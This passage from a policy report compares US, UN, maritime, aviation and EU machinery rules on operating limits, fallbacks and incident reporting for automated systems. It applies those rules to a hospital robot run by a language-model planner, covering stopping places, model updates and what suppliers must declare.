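US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes later through investigations and recalls, as it did after the flood and smoke incidents. Federal law also requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance therefore argues that the UN rules on safety cases and company procedures do not fit well into a US safety standard. Consumer Reports instead argues that, without an independent assessment, a safety case would leave the manufacturer to decide whether its own system was safe enough.

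NHTSA began adapting its rules in 2026. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns an existing standard on gear selection, which assumes a human driver. Streetsblog reports that NHTSA said in July it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The agency also asked for comments, due by 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and what a vehicle should do after a crash. For now, no federal standard specifies what an automated vehicle must do when it leaves its ODD.

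Federal reporting is also narrower than the UN list. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, so they would not normally have to report a robotaxi that stops on a motorway ramp without hitting anything. NHTSA has asked to renew its incident reporting with changes that would reduce companies' work and focus on safety-critical information.

Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether it asked a person to intervene or began an MRC, and whether remote staff were involved. It also asks for the number of miles driven, because ten failed fallbacks in 10,000 miles is a much higher failure rate than ten in ten million.

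California also collects reports of immobilised vehicles and serious system failures. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists nine causes for system failures, including software, weather, construction and loss of communication, but not leaving the ODD. If a car entered heavy rain outside its ODD, the company could record the cause as "weather", which would not show whether the ODD was too wide or the monitor too slow.

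### Ships, aircraft and machinery

The table compares the UN and US rules with those for three other sectors. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is developing a code for autonomous cargo ships, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on machine learning in aviation, and the EU has a Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230.

| Rules | Who defines the operating conditions | At an exit | Who is responsible for the fallback | What someone must report |
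|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for road vehicles | Manufacturer | Reach an MRC where necessary | The system; in some cases a fallback user comes first | Critical and significant events, including a missed MRC |
| US federal rules | Manufacturer | No specific standard yet | Depends on the design | Certain crashes |
| IMO's draft code for ships | The ship's designers and operator, with official approval | Enter a planned fallback state | A human master, who may be ashore | Accidents, under existing maritime rules |
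| EASA's guidance | The company applying for approval | Tell the user that the learned component is outside its limits | Depends on the AI level | Safety occurrences, under existing EU law |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Prevent it by design; alert the supervisor to danger | The machine's safety functions and, where there is one, a supervisor | Machines that present a risk, but not each failed fallback |

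The IMO planned to adopt its code in May 2026 as a voluntary text, with a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. The draft uses an *operational envelope* in place of an ODD. The envelope also states who or what controls the ship in each mode, which makes it harder to overlook the crew's part in the fallback. A human master stays responsible for the ship at every level of autonomy, but a master ashore may still have no time to act, like a sleeping driver in a Level 3 car.

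EASA's scheme is the closest to the hospital's four authority levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. A Level 2 system works with a person who can override it, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no supervision. Level 1 corresponds roughly to *advise* and *recommend*, and Level 3 to *act*. The guidance also separates the operating conditions of the whole system from those of its machine-learning component, much as the hospital separates the robot's ODD from the planner's validated envelope. None of the other texts makes this separation as clearly. The guidance also calls for monitoring whether the component's inputs stay within its limits, but it is not binding law.

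Aviation also has the widest reporting duty of the five. EU law requires pilots and other staff to report many kinds of safety occurrence within 72 hours, even when nobody was hurt. An equivalent rule for the hospital would require staff to report a robot that blocked the resuscitation team's route for a minute without harming anyone.

The Machinery Regulation matters most for the hospital robot, which would probably count as *autonomous mobile machinery*. From January 2027, manufacturers will have to assess the risks of such machines within stated limits of use. The machine must either work in a closed-off area or detect people and obstacles near it.

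Where a machine needs a remote supervisor, the regulation allows that person only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area where it moves. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not operate. Under these rules, someone in the supplier's help centre could send the robot to a wall bay, but driving it through a closed ward to finish a delivery seems to go beyond what is allowed.

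The regulation also bars control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must make it possible to record safety-related software decisions, with the records kept for a year. It is unclear whether these rules cover a language model that no longer learns after delivery, since its behaviour can vary from day to day but its stored parameters stay the same. A cautious supplier would assume they do, because limiting a machine's task and movement space is sensible for any planner.

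### Which duties suit the hospital robot

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It therefore does not apply to indoor robots. Even on the road, it would not cover the choice of destination, which the driving levels also leave out. A car could obey every driving rule and still take a patient to the wrong hospital because its planner chose the wrong destination.

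Most of the duties would still make sense indoors. The table adapts them to the hospital robot.

| Duty in the sector rules | Hospital version | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| State the ODD | The ODD table | Add the planner's own limits |
| Reach an MRC | Stop in a wall bay | List the places where a stop does not count |
| Submit a safety case | Evidence for the gate, monitor and fallback | Add evidence for each type of action the planner may take |
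| Follow traffic rules | Follow the rules on closed rooms and privacy | Turn each ward's rules into checks that software can make |
| Report serious events | Report injuries, blocked routes and late medicines | Add fallbacks that ended in the wrong place |

Model updates are harder to fit into these rules. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that vehicle regulators check how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and changes, instead of approving every updated model again. This would save a lot of work, and an audit could confirm that a supplier tests each version, though not that a particular version reads this hospital's cleaning log correctly. Even if the supplier has passed such an audit, the hospital should keep its rule that a new planner starts again in shadow running.

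Japan proposes examining whether cars driven by a single AI model need their own rules, because it is hard to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour, or find the cause of an accident. For the hospital's planner, a separate gate that records each decision would help investigators find the cause. They would know what the planner proposed and why the gate allowed it, though perhaps not why the planner proposed it.

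The larger gap concerns robots that accept any request. The Machinery Regulation's "movement space" is easy to define for the hospital robot because engineers can draw it on a map. The "defined task" is also clear while the robot only delivers listed items. But the supplier might add an arm and sell the same machine as a general assistant. If the stated task is "helping ward staff", it could include fetching a blanket, moving a drip stand and lifting a patient's leg, although the tests may have covered only fetching the blanket.

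None of the rules in the comparison requires the supplier of such a robot to list the permitted types of instruction, the planner's tools, the model version or the maximum age of the planner's data. A manufacturer may include these in its risk assessment, but it could also omit them and still describe the robot's operating conditions in detail. The rows marked "Planner" in the hospital's ODD table are therefore a voluntary safeguard.

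The hospital could use its purchase contract to require the supplier to meet the requirements in those rows, announce each new model version in advance, and report every fallback and where the robot stopped. The UN rules did not define an unsafe stopping place when SAE commented on them, but the hospital can, because it has already mapped the places where the robot must not stop. Software can then check every stop against that map, so that a robot stopped in front of a fire door is not recorded as a successful fallback.
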